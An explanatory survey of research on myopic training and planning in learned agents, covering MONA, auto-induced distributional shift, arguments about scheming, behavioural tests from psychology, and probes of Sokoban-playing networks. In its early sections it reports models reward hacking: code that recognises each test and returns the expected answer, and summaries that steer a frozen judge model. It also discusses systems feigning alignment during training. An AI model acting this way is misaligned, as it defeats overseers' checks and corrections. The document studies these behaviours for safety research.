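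An agent trained with MONA misses any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. They don't recommend the method for current systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

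The protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by having a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make the decision. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards the right answer. The hack returned because the reward for the first step again depended on what the summary led to.

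Single-step hacks remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent may also stumble into a multi-step hack if the first step happens to earn a good reward by itself. Optimising over a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that optimises one step ahead gets 91 points and one that optimises two steps ahead gets −91.

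Results in a fourth environment were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more, but they settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Including later rewards in the objective was therefore not enough to teach them a far-sighted strategy. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, in which episodes were long and both agents were changing at once.

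These experiments show how the loss affects far-sighted behaviour but provide little evidence of lookahead. The agent that blocks the camera after value iteration is a table, and it uses no prediction when it moves the first box. The language models might have worked out in step one what they would do in step two, or training might have reinforced easy tests because high rewards tended to follow them. In the loan task, the ordinary model at first wrote summaries that would also have swayed an untrained copy of itself, and its two steps came to depend on each other only later. This shows coordination, which repeated reinforcement of both steps could produce without any forecast.

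### Short-sighted learners inside a longer selection process

Earlier experiments show that an objective can be short-sighted even when the training process as a whole is not. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose outputs change their later inputs. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting what users will click, or by making their tastes more predictable.

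Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should learn to defect, and it almost always did when Krueger and colleagues trained it with a simple policy-gradient method alone.

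The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop. Several agents learn in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate received the benefits a step later, so the outer loop copied them.

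These agents cannot have been planning, because each one observes nothing and its whole policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Their behaviour became far-sighted because the outer loop favoured numbers with good long-term results.

Agents cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step and evaluated them only on that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent likely to cooperate now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. A similar correlation can mislead an agent trained without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also trained five agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again with a discount factor of 0. Three of the five kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A Q-learner tends to repeat its last action, so most of its experience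 is of defection following defection, which gives a reward of −0.5, and cooperation following cooperation, which gives 0. It can therefore estimate cooperation to be about as valuable as defection, even though defecting gives a higher reward after either action.

A supervised version of the test produced the same failure. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number perfectly predictable on the next round. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often made a worse prediction on one round to make the next round easier.

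Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so the outer loop favours the learner that cooperated less strongly. In both tests, this brought the behaviour back to near its normal level, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten learners and the outer loop ran at every step.

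They also simulated a news service where showing people a topic increases their interest in it, and people use the service more when the top article interests them more. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster than ordinary training did. Context swapping did not work well here, so success in the simple tests doesn't guarantee success in a more complicated environment.

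### Whether a short training horizon keeps a system short-sighted

Some alignment researchers hope to make AI systems safer by training them only on short-term results, since a system that cares only about its current task has little reason to deceive its developers for the sake of a later goal. Researchers in this debate usually divide time into episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity whose results can affect the training signal. It can last for many steps, so a system may care about results many steps ahead but not about anything after the episode ends.

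The online essay *Non-myopia stories* collects arguments that a system trained without future terms in its loss could still become far-sighted. One is that people plan when they write, so a model that learns to predict their text may learn to reproduce the results of that planning. In the essay's example, a language model asked how Elon Musk would run a business could simulate his long-term aims along with his style. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is a clear case of such imitation, since it learned to copy the moves of an engine that searches. But such a network may rely on stored patterns, so imitation is a better explanation of far-sighted behaviour than of planning. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent optimal for immediate outcomes needs no world model. Their proof does not settle whether an imitating network plans or relies on stored patterns.

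Another route, which the essay credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, involves rewards based on a forecast. MONA's approval is one such reward. Suppose an AI system adds features to a program, and a person rates each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. The system could earn high ratings by simulating the launch and counting the users itself. Each episode ends with the rating, but training would then have produced a system that predicts events long after the episode and acts on the prediction.

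The example does not fully support the essay's conclusion that such a system has long-term goals. The system might be trying to attract users or trying to please the rater, and these goals lead to the same choices whenever the rater's guesses are right. They lead to different choices when the rater overestimates how many users a feature will attract. Training would then favour the system that tries to please the rater, because the reward doesn't depend on the true number of users.

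*Non-myopia stories* also suggests that training may favour long-term goals because they are simpler. For example, "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until midnight", which adds a deadline. The essay takes a more complex argument from the researcher Evan Hubinger, about a system that has the wrong goal and knows that training will change that goal. If the system came to care about the future, it might behave as its developers want in order to protect its goal, and so earn more reward in the present. The essay offers no experimental evidence for either argument, but bases its argument about outer loops on Krueger and colleagues' results. It adds that engineers act as a weak outer loop when they keep the best of many training runs, though nobody knows whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

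Commenters on the essay disagree about what training a stamp-collecting agent would produce. One expects an agent that repeats whatever led to stamps in the past. Another replies that an agent with a predictive model would outperform it, because it could respond to a change before losing any reward. In a further reply, a commenter objects that this holds only if the model is accurate, nothing in the environment exploits its errors, and no simpler policy does as well with the same amount of computation. The answer depends on how varied the environment is and how much capacity a network needs to store good responses, and the length of the episode doesn't determine either of these.

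In *Scheming AIs*, a report on AIs that behave well during training to gain power later, Carlsmith considers whether longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely. If an episode lasts a month, training can penalise a system for ignoring what happens three weeks later. Training can't directly reward concern for what happens in a trillion years, and it penalises a system that gives up reward within the month for something after it. The same argument applies to a five-minute episode.

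Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes raise the risk somewhat. A system trained on them would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and would have better models of them, so less would have to change for it to acquire a long-term goal. He presents this as plausible. He also describes an intuition that a system which cares about a month will more easily come to care about the indefinite future, but he calls it very hazy.

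He also worries about short episodes that people score by their expected long-term results, as in the feature-rating example, because the episode's length then doesn't limit how far ahead the system learns to think. A person's forecast is also less precise than the real outcome. A rater may see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will cause harm along the way, so training could instil a worse long-term goal than the rater intended. Farquhar and colleagues see human forecasts as safer than outcomes because an agent gains nothing from strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The two positions are compatible because theirs concerns which strategies training rewards, while his concerns which goals a system might acquire from being rewarded. MONA's experiments test only the rewarded strategies, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that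 the method removes an incentive without guaranteeing what the policy will do.

A system can also plan far ahead to reach a short-term goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI system for a plan and then for each next step. The system's only goal is a high reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions but can't come up with them, the system's best way to earn that reward is to work out what will succeed over the year. This depends on the person's judgement, because a system that can earn the same reward with a plan that merely looks good has no incentive to find one that works.

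## Behavioural tests and how a reactive learner can pass them

Animals can't explain how they choose, so psychologists usually tell planning from habit with a revaluation test. The experimenter changes the value of an outcome, gives the animal no new practice at reaching it, and checks whether its first choice changes. An animal that predicts where its actions lead can adjust immediately, whereas one acting from habit relies on stored values that still reflect the old outcome.

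*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual form of the test. An animal learns to press two levers that each deliver food pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. No pellets arrive during the test, so the animal can't relearn by tasting them. If it avoids the lever for the spoiled flavour, it must have linked that lever to a specific outcome. The other lever is a control, because an animal that has been ill may be less keen to press anything. Animals tend to pass early in training and can fail after extensive training, so a result applies to the stage of learning at which the animal was tested.

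### Revaluing the prize at B

In the A/B example, the trained agent goes Right towards the prize at B because its table lists a value of 9 for that choice and 1 for Left. An experimenter then cuts the reward at B to 0 and starts the agent there several times, so that the agent lowers its estimate for B without revisiting A. Back at A, a planner goes Left, while the table-based agent still goes Right.

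Only this first choice distinguishes the table-based agent from the planner. Once the table-based agent has gone Right and reached B, its update rule replaces the 9 with 0, so on the next visit to A it goes Left, as the planner does.

An agent can also pass the test without looking ahead at the moment of choice. Some learning algorithms store past steps and keep training on them. If the agent replays its old step from A to B after the prize disappears, the value of Right falls to 0 before the test begins, and the agent then picks Left by looking up the stored values. If the prize instead switched between 10 and 0 many times during training, an agent with a memory could store one response for each case, going Right if B had the prize last time and Left if it didn't.

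Failing the test doesn't rule out planning either. Many neural networks have fixed weights once training ends. If such a network also has no memory of its recent visits to B, it has no information that the prize has gone, so it will go Right even if it plans every move.

### The two-step task

A revaluation test yields one informative choice per agent, so Daw and colleagues designed a task in 2011 that repeats a small revaluation on every trial. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, describe it with coloured states. The participant chooses left or right and arrives in a pink or a blue state. Left leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30%, and right does the reverse. Each state offers two options, each of which may or may not give a reward. In the original version, the chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant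 has to keep learning.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose all the estimated values start at 0.5 and each update moves an estimate halfway to the result. The participant goes left, lands in blue through a rare transition, and gets a reward of 1. A simple reactive learner credits the choice it made, so the value of left rises to 0.75 while right stays at 0.5, and the learner will tend to go left again.

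A planner credits the blue state, whose value rises to 0.75, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575 \qquad \text{right: } 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

It will tend to switch to right, because right is the more reliable way back to blue. The table shows what each learner tends to do next in all four cases.

| What happened on the last trial | Reactive learner | Planner |
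|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | repeat | repeat |
| Reward after a rare transition | repeat | switch |
| No reward after a common transition | switch | switch |
| No reward after a rare transition | switch | repeat |

Psychologists call the two strategies model-free and model-based. In this usage, "model-free" describes how an agent chooses, not how it was trained. People who do the task usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

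### How reactive learners produce the planner's pattern

The original task is so random that good choices barely increase the reward, which makes it a poor task for animals. Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a reduced version. Common transitions occur 80% of the time, each state has only one option, and one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. These reward probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version the simple reactive learner shows the planner's pattern, even though its update ignores which transition occurred.

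The cause is what the learner had learned before the trial. If pink is currently the good state, left is the correct choice. A trial on which the learner goes left has a $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 80\%$ chance of ending in one of the two events after which a planner repeats its choice. If the learner goes right, the chance is 20%. By this point the learner usually values left more highly, so it tends to go left on this trial and again on the next. Sorting the trials by their events will therefore show more repeats after the same events that make a planner repeat.

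Feher da Silva and Hare trace the effect to unequal rewards. In their simulations, it appears when one state is always rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and it disappears when both are rewarded 50% of the time. Slow changes in the reward probabilities also produce it, since one state then stays better for a long time. Akam and colleagues corrected for the effect by adding a variable to the statistical analysis for whether each choice was correct. The reactive learner's false pattern then vanished, while the planner's pattern shrank by about a third. In the original task the false effect is tiny, and they don't think it undermines the existing human studies.

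Statistics help less if the learner remembers more than the experimenter assumed. What Akam and colleagues call a reward-as-cue agent treats the last trial's result as a signal for what to do next. Its whole policy is a table with four entries:

- after a reward in pink, go left
- after a reward in blue, go right
- after no reward in pink, go right
- after no reward in blue, go left

This reproduces the planner's column exactly. The table doesn't record that left usually leads to pink and never needs updating when the good state changes. An experimenter can distinguish the agent from a planner by checking whether trials before the most recent one affect its choice. They have no effect on this agent, whereas the influence of past trials on a planner fades gradually.

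Their latent-state agent also passes that check. It estimates which state is currently the good one and has a fixed response for each state. Starting from even odds, one reward in pink raises the probability that pink is good to $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 80\%$, and another raises it to 94%, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. Because the evidence accumulates, the influence of past trials fades as it does in a planner. The agent arguably understands something about its world, but it doesn't predict where an action leads.

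Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the latent-state agent from the planner by fitting a model of each to the choices, but the differences in fit were small even with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials. A person typically does about 200 trials after being told how the task works, and Akam and colleagues think this makes strategies like the latent-state agent's unlikely in most human studies. They worry more about animals that train for a long time. Artificial agents usually train for even longer, so this concern is stronger for them.

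Planning can also look like habit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) examines the idea that people plan over ready-made sequences, as when someone decides to tie their shoes without considering each loop. A participant might commit to "left, then the upper option" before seeing which state comes up. If the sequence is rewarded, she raises its value and goes left again, even when the reward followed a rare transition. She chose the sequence by predicting its result, but her choices match the reactive column. Morris and Cushman removed this overlap by changing the task so that rewards ranged from −5 to 5, and found that people use both planned sequences and reactive choices of single actions. A reactive pattern in the original task is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot plan.

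### When planning earns more than habit

Training on reward does little to favour planning when planning brings no extra reward, as in the original two-step task. Akam and colleagues tuned each simulated agent to maximise its reward, and the planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials, compared with 55.8% for the simple reactive learner and 50% for random choice.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, confirmed this across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice. They then identified five changes that together make planning pay:

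- **Wider differences in reward.** If the chances range from 0 to 100% instead of 25 to 75%, the average gap between two options doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.
- **Faster drift.** In the original task the chances change so slowly that a reactive learner can keep up. Very fast drift would be no better, since there would be nothing stable to learn.
- **Certain transitions.** A planner that wants to reach blue gains little from its knowledge if it ends up in pink 30% of the time.
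- **One option per state.** With two options in each state, both states probably contain a fairly good one, so it matters less which state the agent reaches.
- **Points instead of wins and losses.** A payoff of 0.74 points shows an option's value at once, whereas a 74% chance of winning takes many trials to estimate.

Each change does little alone. All five together strengthened the relationship between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

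Every transition in the new task is certain, so rare transitions can no longer distinguish a planner from a reactive learner. The task instead starts each trial with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. If the red planet gives a large reward after a flight with one pair, a planner will also pick the red-bound ship from the other pair. A simple reactive learner keeps separate values for the four ships and has to learn about each pair from experience.

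Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, who did 125 trials of either the original task or the new one. They fitted a model with a planning weight, where 0 means purely reactive and 1 means purely planning. The median weight was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. In the original task, people with higher weights earned hardly any more ($r = 0.10$, which could be chance), but in the new task the correlation was 0.55. People therefore seem to plan more when planning earns them more. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that negative rewards or deterministic transitions might have prompted more planning without anyone weighing whether it was worth the effort.

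For a trained network, the more important comparison is between planning and the best reactive alternative. In the reduced task of Akam and colleagues, the planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple reactive learner on 59.4%, but the latent-state agent did about as well as the planner. An agent gets more reward in that task by keeping track of the good state, and it then needs only a fixed response to each state. An agent may also be able to do well in the spaceship task without planning, by storing "red gave a high reward last time" together with one response for each pair of ships.

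### Networks that acquire the pattern through training

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) tested whether model-free training can produce the planner's pattern. They used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on many episodes of a two-step task. The network carried information from one step to the next in its activations, and it also received its last action and reward as inputs. The researchers then froze its weights, so it could store what it learned during a test episode only in its activations. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because slow weight changes during training produce a network that can learn quickly without further weight changes.

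The frozen network behaved like a planner. After a reward that followed a rare transition, it tended to switch choices, and an analysis going back five trials gave a similar result. In one trained network, the prediction errors (how much each result differed from what the network had expected) closely followed those of a planning algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and had almost no relationship to those of a reactive one.

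So a training rule that only reinforces what worked can produce a network that adapts in a more sophisticated way than the rule does, but it is less clear that the network plans. Wang and colleagues used a version in which the two states give reward with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so whenever one is good the other is bad. The reduced task has the same structure, and in it the latent-state agent is very hard to distinguish from a planner.

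In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) examined this directly in their own networks. They fitted several families of strategy to the networks' choices, and the planning and latent-state families fit better than the others. On individual trials, however, only the latent-state strategy predicted choice probabilities consistent with the networks'. The networks also moved closer to that strategy the longer they trained. This is a short conference abstract, and the networks were not the ones Wang and colleagues trained, so it doesn't settle what happened in the 2018 experiment. It does match what one would expect from the rewards, since an agent doesn't need to work out where left leads in a task where left always leads mostly to pink.

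The pattern can also depend on how much complexity the training allows. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent from two recurrent networks with the same inputs. A control policy $\pi$ picks the actions, and a default policy $\pi_0$ learns a simplified version of what the control policy does. Training maximises

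$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\bigl[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $L(\pi_0)$ measures how complex the default policy is, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of both penalties.

On a two-step task, the control policy showed the planner's pattern and the default policy showed the reactive one. Removing the control network moved the agent's behaviour away from the planner's pattern. This division appeared only with carefully chosen settings. Over a broader range of settings, the patterns were often mixed, and either network could show either pattern. The same task and kind of objective can therefore produce different behavioural patterns, depending on how heavily the objective weights complexity.

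The agent also became less flexible with practice. Moskovitz and colleagues first rewarded it for pressing a lever and then gave the rewards whether or not it pressed. The longer it had trained, the more slowly it stopped pressing, because the default policy had learned the habit and the penalty kept the control policy close to the default. Animals show the same effect. A test that finds flexible behaviour halfway through training may therefore not find it at the end.

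### Which marks of planning behaviour can establish

Behaviour directly shows only one of the four marks of planning, which is that the agent changes its action when the consequences change. Stored responses can also produce this change unless the test rules them out.

One control is to change where actions lead as well as what outcomes are worth. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally swapping the transitions in the two-step task, so that left now leads mostly to blue. A planner that keeps learning the transitions can adjust, but the rule "reward in pink, go left" no longer works. The swap makes a latent-state strategy harder to learn, but not impossible. Two possible good states and two possible layouts give only four combinations, and a network trained on all four could store a response to each. Moskovitz and colleagues used such swaps and announced them with a cue, which would make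 these responses easier to learn. A stricter test would introduce the swap only after training and let the agent discover it by observation.

An agent that uses the successor representation, which stores where actions eventually lead, also fails when the route changes. In the A/B example, it would store that Right leads to B one step later and multiply this by B's current reward. It therefore passes the revaluation test and goes Left when the prize drops to 0. Suppose a corridor is then added between A and B, and later changed to lead to an empty room. The experimenter starts the agent in the changed corridor and then returns it to A. A planner combines two facts, that Right leads to the corridor and that the corridor now leads to an empty room, and goes Left. The successor-representation agent still has B stored as the eventual result of Right, so it goes Right until it has practised the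 whole route again.

An experimenter also needs to know what reactive agents would do on the exact task. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend simulating both kinds of learner before running each new version of a task, because small design changes can alter the expected pattern of results. Simulations for networks with memory should include the reward-as-cue and latent-state agents. The task should also reward planning, because otherwise an agent that can plan may fail for lack of an incentive to do so. The test must block replay of old experience between the change and the first choice.

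An agent that passed the corridor test under these conditions would have combined two things it learned separately, which is good evidence that it has a world model and uses it. Its choice would not show when it combined them. It might have predicted the empty room when it returned to A, or revised its stored values while still in the corridor. The choice also would not show that the agent compared alternatives by their results, since it could have rejected Right and then chosen Left out of habit.

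## Inside Sokoban agents trained on long-run reward

Three studies have looked inside Sokoban agents for signs of planning, which behavioural tests can't confirm. The agents learned the game through model-free training, from reward alone.

The standard levels are 10-by-10 grids with walls around the edge, which leaves an 8-by-8 area containing four boxes and four targets. If that area had no inner walls, the boxes could occupy $\binom{64}{4} = 635{,}376$ sets of squares, with the player on any of the other 60, for a total of about 38 million positions.

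A computer could easily store a table with 38 million entries, but the table would cover only one level. Each level has different walls and targets, so the best move for the same arrangement of boxes also differs. The training set has 900,000 levels, and the researchers test the agents on levels outside it. A reactive agent would therefore have to rely on general patterns, such as "never push a box into an empty corner".

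### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The network in these studies, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), comes from *An investigation of model-free planning*, by Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory and updates it at every step. In a convolutional LSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board, here with 32 numbers for each square. The first number from every square forms one channel, the second forms another, and so on, so each channel covers the whole board.

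To update a square, the network combines the memory of that square and its eight neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. It uses the same kernels everywhere on the board. The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick. If $s_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous move, $i_t$ is the encoded board and $f$ is one run through the stack, then

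$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The network therefore performs nine layers of computation per move and carries the result forward to the next one.

The reward and the discount factor of 0.97 are the ones described earlier for Bush and colleagues' agent, and the agent also loses 1 when it pushes a box off a target. The training method, V-trace, changes the weights in the direction

$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

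where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far and $v_\theta(h_t)$ is its own estimate of the return. The quantity $g_t$ combines the rewards that followed with an estimate of those still to come. An action becomes more likely if it turned out better than the network expected.

This was the strongest result on the task in 2019. The table shows the percentage of new levels from the easiest of three sets that each network solved.

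| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (deep, without memory) | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A (imagines outcomes with a learned model) | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM with a flat memory | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC (built like a search tree) | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | 12 | 56 |

I2A, ATreeC and the value iteration network have structures designed for planning, yet all three did worse than a plain convolutional network. I2A scored below the 90% its creators reported, and Guez and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training.

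A high score on the easy levels is weak evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC with one layer and one tick, and erased its memory before every move, but it still solved about 95% of them. They built a medium set from levels that this network failed ten times in a row, and a hard set from levels that a stronger DRC failed to solve. The best agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones.

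### Extra thinking time

In the thinking-time test, Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could keep computing while the board stayed the same. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, but the LSTM with a flat memory did not improve.

Extra time would help a search procedure, but it would also help a reactive network whose memory takes a few steps to settle. To find out how a network used the time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On levels that it solved only with the extra steps, it had put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. This suggests that the extra time often stops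 the network from making an attractive push that makes the level unsolvable.

More time doesn't always help. The success rate fell slightly when the researchers forced more than 16 steps, and the network solved one Sokoban level with up to 16 extra steps but failed with 32 or more.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in a DRC(3,3) that they trained for 250 million steps. They gave every square two labels. One, mentioned earlier, is for the player's next step onto the square. The other is for the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended.

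Bush and colleagues' main probes each have 160 weights and use only the 32 numbers stored at a square to predict which of five labels it has. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which weights each label equally and penalises both missed and false detections.

The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Including the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly helped the activation probes, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square. However, the raw-board probe is a weak baseline because its input covers at most nine squares. Even the activations of a reactive network that had stored many patterns could predict the agent's later moves better than nine squares of the board do.

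Stronger evidence comes from how the decoded plan changes over time. The researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, and scored the probes after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely with more ticks. If the agent simply looked up its response in a single step, the plan would not need to improve gradually.

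One attractive route that the agent dropped led down a short corridor towards a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have reached the box's other side to push it the rest of the way. The agent's plan changed over the next few ticks. In other levels, the agent swapped which box it planned to push to which target.

Routes also seemed to grow from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, for several boxes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard pathfinding method. It suits a network whose kernels reach only one square at a time, because growing a route from both ends takes about half as many updates as growing it from one. Bush and colleagues also saw plans form on boards with no player and on boards with more boxes than any in training. These too are selected examples.

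### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has 32 weights for each label, and adding those weights to the activations at a square pushes the network towards representing that label there. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, for the player in some levels and for a box in others. They added the weights for "never" at the squares of the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the first step of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

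They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

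The random edits sent the player the long way in roughly 30% of cases, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network near the short route. The results of the random edits also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. But the probe-based edits worked much more often at every layer. The researchers had specified only the beginning of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. The plan decoded after the edit showed the new route.

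Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps of early training. Copies with clearer plan representations gained more from extra thinking time. This fits the view that the network uses the plans during that time, but many abilities improve together during training, so the interventions are better evidence.

### Plans fifty steps long

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard levels. Their probe for box movements had an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

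In a harder test than the one on the handmade levels, the researchers picked moments in hard levels and tried to make a box go in a different direction. This worked 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from edits that would have trapped a box against a wall, which the network tended not to follow. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not trap the box, the rate rose to 82.5%. Editing the player's planned path had much less effect, with a best-case rate of 20.7%. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and then fit the player's movements around that.

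When the researchers stopped intervening partway through a poor route, the network usually found a better one and followed it. It could therefore abandon a plan already in its memory.

The agent also had a habit of walking in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Discounting over a six-step delay also multiplied all later rewards by $0.97^6 \approx 0.83$, so the delay was worthwhile only if it raised the expected reward by at least a fifth. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent paces to gain time for computation.

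Several results support them:

- Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removes about 75% of these early circles.
- At the start of a circle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at matching moments in other episodes. During circles the score improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise.
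- When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- In a separate experiment, they trained agents that could also stand still at a lower cost than moving. The lower the cost, the more often the agents stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

The agent still paced after two billion training steps, although an optimal policy with unlimited storage would never need to pause to think. A network with only nine layers of computation per move can get more reward by using extra moves to do more computation. The agent learned to do this from the reward for solving the level, without being rewarded directly for thinking.

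### How kernels extend a plan

Probes can show that a plan is present but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced that process in the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They could read the plan from the network's channels without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry part of the plan for the boxes, the player or both, and the researchers call these path channels.

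Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. Separate channels are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel represents the later push until the earlier one is done, and then the short-term channel represents it.

To test whether these channels matter, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, leaving only information from the current step. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels.

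The kernels between these channels make the plan longer. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 7, to its right. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. When the network reads the board, it marks the "box right" channel near the box and near the target. In the simplest case, these marks are on squares 1 and 6. The kernels then fill the gap:

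| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | → | | | | | → |
| After one update | → | → | | | → | → |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | → |

An idealised version of the calculation for square $x$ is

$$a_{\text{new}}(x) = a(x) + w\,a(x-1) + w\,a(x+1)$$

where $a$ is the value in the "box right" channel and $w$ is a positive weight. The term $a(x-1)$ comes from the forward kernel. If a box will be pushed right from square $x-1$, it will land on square $x$, where it can be pushed right again. The term $a(x+1)$ comes from the backward kernel: a box that must be pushed right from $x+1$ could have arrived there by a push from $x$. The real network spreads this calculation over several channels and gates.

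The network's weights encode the fact that, in Sokoban, a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next board. This fact is part of a world model that the network uses to work out later steps before making the first one.

Other kernels let a route turn, for example by connecting "box right" on one square to "box down" on the next. Their weights are smaller, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it. Walls and targets add negative values, which keep the route from running through a wall or past its target.

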